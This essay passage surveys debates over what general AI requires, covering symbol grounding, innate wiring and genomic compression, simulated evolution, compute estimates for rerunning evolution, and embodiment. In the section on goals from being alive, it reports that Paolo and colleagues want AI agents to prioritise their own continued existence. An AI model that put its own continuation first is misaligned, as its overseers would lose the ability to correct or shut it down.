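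### Harnad's dictionary and Bender and Koller's octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic reason to doubt that symbols alone can be about anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his thought experiment, in which someone who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more characters, never to a horse or a cup of tea. The dictionary means something to Chinese readers, but Harnad called that kind of meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).

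Harnad's proposed solution to the problem, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains it, is that the senses ground a basic set of symbols, and combinations of those symbols supply the rest. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad argues that ChatGPT lacks this sensory base and so doesn't understand what it writes. He admits he is surprised by how well it performs, and suggests that regularities in language itself, visible only at a very large scale, may make up for some of what is missing.

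Bender and Koller turned the problem into an argument about language models. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

that pairs each expression e in E with the communicative intents i in I that it can convey. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. A model trained only on text sees many examples of e and never an i, so in their view it can't learn the relation, however much text it gets.

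Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, the octopus can only offer the kind of praise B used to send. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

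The story contains a claim about meaning and a prediction about behaviour. Today's chatbots count against the prediction, since they readily give practical advice about bears. The octopus had only two people to listen to, whereas web text includes explanations of bears, sticks and levers from a vast number of writers. Bender and Koller had considered this objection, and answered that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses because people constantly have new things to say. But their answer works only if the octopus can't find general rules, and Sutskever thinks good prediction requires finding them.

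The claim about meaning could still be true, but it covers less of today's training than it did in 2020. In another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then has to run a program. They argue that it can't, because a program's meaning is how it turns inputs into outputs, and the code alone doesn't show this. They grant that a learner able to interpret the tests included with some code would have partial grounding. They also grant that suitable extra data, such as photographs linked to text, could help with ordinary language. Developers now train models on images as well as text, and let them run programs and see whether the tests pass. By Bender and Koller's standard, such a model has had access to some of what code means.

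### Vector grounding

Words for physical things are a harder case. LLMs turn words into vectors, long lists of numbers that reflect how people use each word, whereas the programs Harnad criticised handled words as arbitrary symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's question about symbols applies to vectors too, since a vector for "horse" also needs some connection to horses.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people mean by grounding, and consider one of them, reference, to be the central problem. On the theories they draw on, a state inside a system refers to something if the state has the right causal and historical relation to that thing. They think some LLMs have such a history, especially those that developers fine-tuned on human ratings of their answers. For example, if a rater marks down an answer that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a fact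 about Australia has affected the model's weights. They conclude that reference requires neither a body nor images, and that neither guarantees it. They do not claim that the models understand anything.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects this optimism. It argues that LLMs get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they rely on people to deal with the world and put the results into language. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes much the same dependence on people more favourably. When people use words to refer to things, they leave traces in how the words relate to one another, and training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside the model.

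On both accounts, a model is connected to the world through people who had contact with the things they wrote about. That connection may be enough for a model to perform well on subjects that people have already described in detail. But a person or machine has to examine a newly discovered material before there is any text about it for a model to learn from.

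## The view that evolution's contribution must be reproduced

Many young animals can do difficult things before they have had time to learn them. Some researchers think what these animals inherit also lets them learn quickly later, and that machines will need an equivalent to match them. These researchers mostly judge intelligence by how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, which makes the learner's starting point very important.

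Proponents disagree about how to reproduce evolution's contribution. Some care only about the result, a network as well prepared as a newborn brain, and would let engineers produce it by any method. Others want to repeat the process by letting artificial creatures evolve in a simulated world.

### Zador's case for innate wiring

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued for innate wiring in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). At the time, networks that recognised images needed very large numbers of labelled examples. One system that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million question-and-answer pairs. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would take almost four months to ask that many. Nobody labels most of what a child sees.

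Many AI researchers concluded that children must have a far better method of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador accepts that such a method may exist, but many animals function well too soon after birth for learning to have contributed much. A colt walks within hours, and spiders can hunt from birth. An experiment with deer mice also rules out copying. Closely related species of these mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raised pups of another, the pups still dug the kind of burrow their biological parents dig.

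Natural selection favours innate skill in some conditions and learning in others. Zador compares a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth with one that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If the adults are equally capable, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. Selection favours learning when animals that learn reach a higher adult level than instinct would allow, for example when their surroundings change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

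Innate and learned abilities also work together. Rats have brain cells that become active only in particular places, and together these cells form a map. The map appears the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so the tendency to make one is innate, but its contents depend on where the rat has been. Similarly, human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn whose face is whose.

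For general intelligence, these mixed cases probably matter more than burrowing, which, like homing in pigeons, is a skill the whole species shares. Zador acknowledges that humans are an outlier and spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. Humans are also the most generally intelligent animal. If evolution's contribution is essential, it is more likely to be a foundation for learning than a set of finished skills.

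Zador also makes the stronger claim that what people call general intelligence is so closely tied to human abilities that only a machine structured like a brain could achieve it. That claim now looks doubtful. When he made it in 2019, neural networks were nowhere near a four-year-old in language or reasoning. LLMs have since reached olympiad level in mathematics without an inherited, brain-like wiring plan. But they needed trillions of words of text, so his point about efficiency has held up better than his claim about what is achievable.

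### Why every learner needs a prior

No learner can start as a blank slate. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Roughly, if all possible worlds are equally likely, then all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen. As Zador puts it, every method will do badly on some kind of data.

Suppose an animal has tried eight of the ten kinds of berry in a forest, and all the red ones made it ill. The last two kinds are also red. Each could be poisonous or safe, so there are four possibilities consistent with what the animal has tasted. If they are equally likely, avoiding red berries works no better than tossing a coin. The animal can benefit from its experience only if it also assumes something else, such as that berries of the same colour tend to be alike.

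Zador uses a number puzzle to show the same thing. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula

$$f(n) = 2n + \tfrac{4}{3}(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$$

also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for n = 1 to 4, because the second term is zero for each of them. Its fifth value is 42. With a different number in place of 4/3, the fifth value could be anything at all. The data don't favour 10, and people choose it because they prefer simple rules, which is a prior.

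The theorem doesn't specify where a prior has to come from or how much it has to contain. The possibilities in the real world are not all equally likely, so a very general preference for simple patterns might help a learner a great deal. Engineers can also build in more specific assumptions. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, applies the same pattern detector everywhere in the picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Engineers took part of this idea from the visual cortex, but they didn't have to evolve anything to use it. So although the theorem is a good argument against blank slates, it gives only weak support to the view that evolution must be reproduced.

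### How much a genome can pass on

Whatever wiring an animal inherits has to fit into its genome, and Zador calculates how little room there is. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so holds two bits, which gives 6 billion bits in total, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. To describe one connection, a list has to identify the neuron at the other end, and singling out one neuron among 10^11 takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits. The whole list comes to

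$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 37 \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador writes that the genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small, which slightly overstates the gap on his own figures but doesn't change the conclusion. Ignoring the order of each neuron's connections would shorten the list by only about a quarter. The list also leaves out the strength of each connection, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body. If the useful part of the genome is closer to the 49 megabytes mentioned earlier, the list is almost ten million times too long.

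A very small animal's genome could list every connection between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024).

In a large brain, genes can supply only compact rules for growing connections. One such rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", is enough to wire a grid of any size. The cortex seems to rely on more interesting rules that repeat similar circuits, since the areas that handle vision and hearing are wired quite similarly.

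Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, which suggests that the human genome didn't strictly need to stay so small. A rule that fits into a small genome has to apply to a great many neurons, and such rules may keep working in new circumstances where a detailed list would fail.

The arithmetic is also mildly encouraging for engineers, since whatever they would have to reproduce takes up less than a gigabyte. But something small can be very hard to find, such as a forgotten twenty-character password.

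### The genomic bottleneck algorithm

Zador suggests that training a network combines the roles of evolution and individual learning, so "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". This is close to Karpathy's description of pretraining. But developers who adapt a trained network to a new task usually copy most or all of its weights, whereas animals pass on only the compact rules.

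Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested what happens when a network's weights have to pass through a similar bottleneck. They used a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain. Every neuron in the large network has a label of ones and zeros, which loosely stands for the molecules that help real neurons find their partners. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of their connection. Running it on every pair of neurons produces all the weights of the large network.

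The researchers wanted a small network G that minimises

$$J(G) = E_0(G) + \lambda H(G)$$

where E_0 is the error the large network makes before it has had any training, H is the amount of information in the small network, and λ sets how much size counts. In practice, they fixed the size and reduced the error. They trained the large network on its task for a while, then trained the small network to imitate the resulting weights. The weights that the small network generated became the large network's next starting point, and the cycle began again. After 500 rounds, what remained was whatever useful structure the small network could express.

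For a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, small networks with 1,973 weights and biases generated the 636,010 weights and biases of a large network. Without further training, the large network recognised 94% of new digits, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% after ordinary training. When the small networks had only 613 weights and biases, a compression of more than a thousandfold, the large network still recognised 79%. For colour photographs in ten categories, a 92-fold compression gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed nearly perfect up to about 3,500-fold compression.

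This is still far from the 600,000-fold compression that Zador's figures require. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest workable genome in their method grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks could allow much greater compression. It is unknown whether a useful brain-sized network would compress that well.

The results on learning are more mixed. In the photograph task, the compressed network started at a higher level, but from there it improved only as fast as a random network at that level would have. A network prepared on digits learned to recognise items of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch, apparently because it first had to unlearn the digits.

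Transfer from the photographs to pictures of house numbers worked much better. Using the compressed version cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the weights directly gave the same reduction, but the compressed version was 92 times smaller. With only the first layer transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes using the compressed version and 4.8 using the direct copy. The early layers respond to simple visual features that many pictures share. The last two layers were too specific to the photographs, and transferring only those made learning slower than starting from scratch.

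With ordinary training, a simulated cheetah often learned to tumble on its head or glide on its back, because these earned about as much reward as running. Networks that had come through a bottleneck made it run normally from the first attempt. When the researchers made gravity 50% stronger, these networks did poorly at first but recovered much faster than direct copies of the ordinary networks. The compression here was less than fivefold, so even a loose bottleneck seems to have discouraged tricks that worked only under the original conditions.

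Shuvaev and colleagues calculated improvements to both networks directly and let the weights learned in one round shape the "genome" of the next, so their procedure isn't natural selection. Their results favour people who want only evolution's result, because the researchers got some of the benefits of a genome without evolving one.

### Evolving intelligence in simulation

The computer scientist Jeff Clune proposes automating much more of the process. In the usual approach, which *AI-GAs* (2019) calls "manual", researchers try to discover the parts of intelligence and assemble them themselves. Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm that would learn on its own how to produce general AI. It would search for good network designs and learning methods, and generate the environments in which learners develop. He thinks either approach could produce general AI first.

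As described earlier, Byrnes thinks people can develop learning methods better by hand than through an automated search. Generating environments would supply the increasingly hard problems that a fixed dataset lacks. POET, a 2019 system that Clune helped develop, did this on a small scale by evolving obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that had to cross them.

In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment with both an outer and an inner loop. Their simulated creatures, called unimals, have a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs. Mutations add or remove limbs, or change their size, density and joints. About 10^18 bodies are possible with fewer than ten limbs.

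Each run began with 576 different bodies. Every creature started with a random neural network as its controller and learned by reinforcement over 5 million interactions with its surroundings. Its average reward at the end was its fitness. The computer then repeatedly picked four creatures at random, chose the fittest as a parent and made a mutated copy of its body. The child learned to control this body from scratch. Each child replaced the oldest creature in the population. A run covered about 4,000 bodies and ten generations, and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

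Some populations evolved on flat ground, some on varied terrain with hills, steps and rubble, and some on varied terrain where they also had to push a box to a target. Gupta and colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each setting, gave them new random controllers and trained them on eight tasks, including climbing a slope and manipulating a ball. Bodies that had evolved pushing a box over varied terrain outperformed those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. The differences were larger when the bodies had a fifth of the training time.

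Later generations also learned faster. Within ten generations, the time needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half, although selection depended only on how well a creature performed at the end of its life. In one lineage that evolved on flat ground, the eighth generation needed a fifth of the time to match the first generation's final performance. This speedup, a bodily form of the Baldwin effect, probably occurred because selection favoured bodies that were more stable and used less energy, and such bodies are easier to control.

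These unimals inherit only a body, so the experiment can't show that evolution produces brains that learn well. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (2023) describes robots that inherited both bodies and controllers. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced each inherited body with a random one but kept the inherited controller. The robots' improvement from learning still grew over the generations, though less steeply than when they inherited bodies too. Good bodies therefore seem to explain part of this growth, and inherited controllers some of the rest.

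Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute went further and removed the reward. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, agents lived on a large grid where they had to collect water, energy and biomass, the material agents are made of. An agent with enough of these could produce a child, whose neural network was a copy of its own with small random changes. Agents that gathered more left more offspring.

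In one kind of world, with sea on one side and a beach on the other, agents that strayed onto land often couldn't find the water again. They died there, and their biomass stayed on the beach. Over time the sea ran out of biomass, and a typical population without a sense of direction died out after about 185,000 steps. When agents had a compass, some of them evolved to walk inland, eat what the dead had left and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and they count it as present once the biomass on land has fallen by at least 10% from its peak. They ran each combination four times:

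| Size of world | Starting agents | Mining with compass | Mining without | Extinct with compass | Extinct without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

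Each cell had only four runs, but another 192 runs at two of the sizes showed the same pattern. Populations died out about 25 times as fast in the 128 × 128 worlds as in the 512 × 512 ones. A large population can survive more bad luck and produces more mutations for selection to act on.

Vision also helped. In the largest ocean world, agents that could see a small patch around them reached average populations of about 63,000, compared with 23,000 for blind ones. The sighted agents attacked each other less often, but about three quarters of their attacks killed another agent.

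Mining appeared without anyone rewarding it, which is impressive, and a run in the largest beach world took only about ten hours on a single graphics processor. But walking inland and back with a compass is far short of general intelligence. These agents also have no memory, and their networks never change during their lives, so evolution in this setup could not make them better learners. The unimals do learn, but they don't inherit anything in their brains. Neither experiment tests whether simulated evolution can produce a brain that learns many things quickly, as the more ambitious version of this view requires.

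Aaron Walsman, who led the Kempner project, wants to find out what an environment and its agents need for particular behaviours to emerge, according to *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026). He doesn't present the project as a route to better AI products in the near term. He hopes larger worlds might eventually produce something comparable to an octopus or a bird, but doesn't know whether this depends on scale or on good design.

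### The price of rerunning evolution

In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the whole evolutionary process. She used the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. As the research organisation Epoch AI explains, there is no single way to measure how much computation "trained" the brain, so Cotra considered six. One of them, the evolution anchor, counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared.

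For most of that time, the typical animal with neurons was tiny. Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any moment, each performing about as much computation as a nematode worm, or 10^4 operations per second (an operation is one addition or multiplication). Over roughly a billion years, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds, this gives

$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

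For comparison, Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. This is among the largest published figures for a single model. Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times larger. She allowed for better algorithms reducing the requirement to about 10^36 operations by 2100, still two billion times the estimate for Grok 4.

All the inputs are very uncertain. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed criticisms of the figure and tried a thermodynamic method instead. Their upper bound was 1.79 × 10^40 operations, less than a fifth of Cotra's number, which hardly changes the comparison. Cotra's figure also covers only what happened inside nervous systems. A simulation would need an environment for the animals too, and simulating the weather, plants and ground could take far more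 computation than simulating their brains.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had made a similar calculation from an estimate of 10^25 neurons worldwide, mostly in insects. They concluded that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. The lower end should probably be about 10^34, the product of their own figures. A year at that speed comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations, close to Cotra's total. They judged that even another century of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power, wouldn't make such a simulation affordable.

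### Whether one rerun would be enough

These estimates assume that evolution, if rerun on a planet like Earth, would usually produce human-level intelligence. The obvious evidence is that it happened here. Some philosophers and AI researchers have gone further and argued that if a blind process could produce such intelligence, engineers should be able to do so too before long.

Shulman and Bostrom object that our own existence is much weaker evidence than it seems of how easily evolution produces intelligence. They describe two possible worlds. In one, evolution has a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life produce it. In the other, this takes so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life succeeds. Observers in either world would find that evolution had produced them, because the planets where it failed have no observers. If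 we live in the second kind of world, a single rerun of evolution would almost certainly fail, and 10^41 operations would be far too low an estimate of the computation needed.

How much weight this objection deserves depends partly on an unsettled question about probability. According to the self-indication assumption, your existence is a reason to favour theories on which there are more observers. There would be many more observers if intelligence evolved easily, so the assumption supports the optimistic answer with little need for fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people find this objectionable.

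Without that assumption, the evidence has to come from facts that our existence doesn't guarantee, such as the intelligence of octopuses and crows. Their ancestors separated from ours long ago, and humans could have evolved whether or not octopuses became clever. Octopus intelligence therefore suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to that level is not extremely unlikely. But the last step to human intelligence could still have been a fluke, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually promising nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many specific ways in which luck could have been necessary, though it doesn't rule out extreme luck altogether. They therefore think evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

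They also explain why engineers might need much less search than evolution did. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, as in the continuing contest between immune systems and parasites. In nature, the same fatal mutations keep recurring, but an engineer could record and avoid them. An engineer could also arrange tests of gradually increasing difficulty, and step in when a population gets stuck with a design that no small change can improve.

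Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much this would save, and suggest it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's figure by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36 operations, which is far out of reach. Reducing it by 10 leaves 10^31, or 20,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. Reducing it by 25 leaves 10^16, which a single modern AI chip could perform in about ten seconds. Since the search could be anything from impossible to trivial, the amount of computation natural evolution used is a poor guide to how much a well-directed search would need.

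Much of the saving in computation would depend on the simulated world. Someone who thinks intelligence can evolve only in surroundings like those of our ancestors would have to simulate realistic physics, and doing so down to the smallest particles would take an infeasible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning directly, without requiring quick reflexes or excellent eyesight, would probably be more efficient. But if abstract reasoning grew out of the skills that animals use to see and move, such an environment might leave out what made it possible.

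## The view that intelligence needs a body

Animals moved and found food long before any of them could reason abstractly. People who think intelligence needs a body think this order matters. Most of them judge general intelligence by the range of tasks it can handle, both physical and intellectual.

People who say intelligence needs a body often mean different things. Some hold that moving and handling things is part of thinking. Others emphasize the data a body collects for the brain, the goals that come from having to stay alive, or the way living things find new uses for whatever is around them. These claims need different evidence, and a robot could meet some of the proposed requirements without meeting the rest.

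### Bodily activity as part of thinking

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch rejected the idea that a mind builds an internal picture of the world and then computes what to do. They held that an animal perceives by moving its eyes and limbs and following how its sensations change, and that its concepts grow out of repeated patterns of movement and sensation. Lickliter (2021), in *Advancing Embodiment Research From a Developmental Point of View*, reports that psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers increasingly see cognition as something people do in the world rather than computation in the brain.

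Some of the evidence comes from a test of what babies know about hidden objects. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the baby finds it. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the baby watches, and many babies still reach for A. The usual explanation was that they don't yet understand where hidden objects go. But according to *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), a baby that fails can pass if researchers put weights on its arms. The baby presumably learns nothing about objects from the weights, which may just disrupt a habit of reaching towards A.

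The same article describes an experiment in which people performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three species of primate. How well the animals predicted the outcome depended partly on how opposable their thumbs were. Both results concern hands and reaching, where a body is most likely to matter. They are also compatible with the ordinary view that the brain does the thinking, after learning from whatever body it has.

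The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reached a similar position by criticising early AI, most famously in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programs at that time stored facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that facts and rules could never capture everyday understanding, because each rule needs further rules about when it applies, while people usually just see what is relevant. In one of his examples, recognising a chair means knowing what it is for. That knowledge depends on people getting tired and on which way their knees bend, and nobody learns it as a list of facts.

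His criticism of rules applies less well to LLMs, since nobody writes rules for them and LLMs can explain what chairs have to do with knees. The remaining claim is that really understanding a chair involves being able to sit on one. That is partly a dispute about what "understanding" means, so better test scores won't settle it.

### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots to support his argument that intelligence needs a body. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he pointed out that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first vertebrates to humans, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move around and react to a changing world, and that AI researchers who started with reasoning had skipped the hard part.

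Most robots of the time worked in stages. They sensed their surroundings, built a model, made a plan and then acted, by which time the surroundings might have changed. Brooks instead built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to movement directly. One robot with a ring of sonar sensors had three:

- The lowest layer avoided collisions. It treated every echo as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength proportional to 1/d² for an object at distance d. A box half a metre away therefore pushed four times as hard as one a metre away.
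- The next layer made the robot wander. It picked a random direction every ten seconds or so and added this to the forces from the obstacles.
- The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them. It overrode the wandering, while the lowest layer went on avoiding obstacles.

No part of the robot kept a full model of the room, because the robot could always use its sensors again. Brooks also got each layer working in the real world before he added the next. Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Herbert's arm started reaching for a can when the wheels stopped turning, without an arrival signal from the part that had driven the robot there.

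These robots show that useful behaviour sometimes needs much less internal modelling than researchers had assumed. It is less clear how the approach would extend to thinking about absent things, such as choosing a present for a friend abroad. Brooks left open how complex behaviour could become without central representations. LLMs have since learned language and mathematics without first learning to move, which counts against his view of the order in which engineers should build abilities. He could still reply that the people who wrote the models' training text had gone through the earlier stages.

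### The body as a source of data

A body also determines what a brain learns from. *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* proposes that intelligence develops when a general-purpose brain adapts to the experiences that a specialised body produces. The psychologist Samantha Wood also presented this framework in March 2026. Eyes, ears, skin and muscles filter raw input into regular patterns. Activity from the body helps to organise the cortex before birth, and the body later produces the experiences from which a newborn learns about objects. A child who turns a cup in her hands sees one object from many angles in a few seconds, whereas a collection of web photographs may show a thousand cups from one angle each.

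On this account, much of evolution's contribution is in the body rather than in the innate brain wiring that Zador emphasised. Wood (2026) tests the idea with "digital twins". Her team raises newborn animals and artificial agents in matching surroundings and gives both the same tests. She reports that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge from general-purpose networks in specialised bodies.

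In *Position*, a call for more research on embodied AI, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) cite a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein as evidence for embodiment. Held and Hein put two kittens in a carousel. One could walk, and its movements turned the carousel and carried the other around. Both saw the same things, but only the kitten in control developed normal vision. But the passive kitten also had a body. It lacked control over what it saw, so the experiment supports learning by acting more directly than it supports having a body. The experiment also tested vision, not general intelligence.

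### Goals that come from being alive

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that people need bodily signals, which he called somatic markers, to make good decisions. A tight stomach, for example, can mark an option as bad before someone has thought it through. According to Bakshi's summary of the evidence, patients who have lost access to these signals make bad decisions even though their logical reasoning is intact. The man Sutskever mentioned, who took hours to choose his socks, fits this description.

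Damasio's group developed an experiment in which people draw cards from four decks. Two pay well at first but lose money over time. Healthy people start to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad deck, sometimes before they can explain what is wrong with it. Patients with damage to a lower part of the frontal lobes don't show this response, and they keep choosing the bad decks.

Paolo and colleagues think LLMs lack something similar, which they call care. In their view, a system with nothing at stake can't care about truth, so it has no reason to correct its knowledge or look for more. They want AI agents to prioritize their own continued existence and their ties with people.

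*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop about neuroscience and AI, includes a stronger version of this view from the computer scientist Alexander Ororbia. He says that a system's computation cannot be separated from the physical thing that carries it out, and that intelligent behaviour is closely connected to the system's continued existence in surroundings that could destroy it.

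Damasio's patients, however, had damaged brains but normal bodies. They had lost a way of evaluating options, which an engineer might be able to build without a body or bodily needs. Fellous himself expects that researchers could implement artificial emotions in software, modelled on how dopamine and similar chemicals adjust brain circuits.

Being alive is also different from having a body. A welding robot has a body but loses nothing when somebody switches it off. Bacteria have no brain, but they must keep themselves alive. Pezzulo and Levin (2026) note that strategies for goal-directed behaviour emerged long before nervous systems. If intelligence depends on the need to survive, connecting an LLM to robot arms won't supply that need.

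### New uses that nobody listed

Paolo and colleagues also draw on an argument about affordances from *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman. Affordances are the things an object or place allows a particular creature to do. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. These uses don't follow from one another, and nobody could list them all in advance.

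According to Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, organisms can find new affordances because they have goals of their own, which arise because they must build and maintain themselves. A computer program works within a set of possibilities that its makers defined. It can recombine those possibilities but cannot add to them, so the three conclude that AI based on algorithms cannot achieve general intelligence.

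The lack of a complete list doesn't seem enough to establish this. Nobody can list every English sentence, yet a limited vocabulary and grammar can generate any number of them. A program that represents the shape and stiffness of objects could work out that a screwdriver will wedge a door, even if no programmer had thought of doors. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that the programmer still chose shape and stiffness as the properties that matter. But an animal's senses and muscles limit it too, and it isn't obvious why maintaining itself would give an animal an ability that no program could have.

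If the argument succeeds, a body won't help, because a robot that runs an ordinary program would have the same limitation as a chatbot.

### The current case for embodied AI

Paolo and colleagues say an embodied agent needs perception, action, memory and learning. One practical advantage of such an agent is that it gathers its own data. A robot that sees, hears and touches an object at the same moment gets matching information from each sense, whereas developers of today's models have to collect and pair that information themselves. Paolo and colleagues would still use LLMs as a starting point, similar to what a baby is born with.

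They define embodiment very broadly, though. Anything that perceives its environment, interacts with it, learns from it and adapts counts as embodied, including an intelligent router that learns from network traffic. They consider the systems that recommend social media posts closer to embodiment than LLMs, because the recommendation systems learn almost entirely from how users respond. They also say that future personal assistants based on LLMs could be embodied agents in a world of symbols. With a definition this broad, they are mostly arguing that intelligence needs interaction and continual learning.

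Fellous and colleagues define an embodied system as a physical, biological or simulated one that senses its surroundings, acts on them and keeps its identity over time. They say a body might matter because having one forces a brain to predict. Signals take time to travel between the senses, brain and muscles, so an animal that only reacted to what it had just sensed would always be late. Someone catching a ball, for example, has to move her hand to where the ball will be. The models that the brain builds to make these predictions can later help with planning.

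They hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, though a body may not be enough. They also suggest that LLMs may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be key to the "actual" kind. If the two kinds did equally well on every task, it is hard to see what test could tell them apart.

The workshop's participants don't all put it this way. Christopher Kanan thinks the term AGI now covers two goals. He describes the near-term one as something like the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which can answer almost anything and act through software but has no goals of its own. He expects only the other, human-like AI, to need some form of embodiment, along with continual learning.

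Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, concede that many human-level abilities don't require a body. But they think abstract planning ultimately does, because a planned route is useless if the ceiling is too low or the floor can't carry the load. They add that language gives only one interpretation of a situation. For instance, an explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually relies on people having eaten similar bananas. That is true, but a model can learn from those people's reports instead.

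Tan and Jaiswal also predicted that most discerning researchers wouldn't be convinced until they saw a robot cope with the real world for a long time, though Chen and colleagues were convinced without seeing one.

### Einstein's elevator

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a different case in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) by asking how people invent scientific theories. The paper uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case, as when someone who knows that glasses break on tiles concludes that this falling glass will break. Induction finds the rule from many broken glasses. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising, as when someone blames a cat on the table for splinters on the floor. Zahavy thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are getting good at deduction, but lack abduction.

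His example is Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity. In Newton's physics, a falling object obeys

$$m_i\, a = m_g\, g$$

The inertial mass m_i measures how strongly the object resists acceleration, and the gravitational mass m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experiments had shown that the two were equal to within about one part in a billion. The acceleration a therefore equals g for every object, which is why heavy and light things fall equally fast in a vacuum. Newton's theory did not explain why the two masses were equal.

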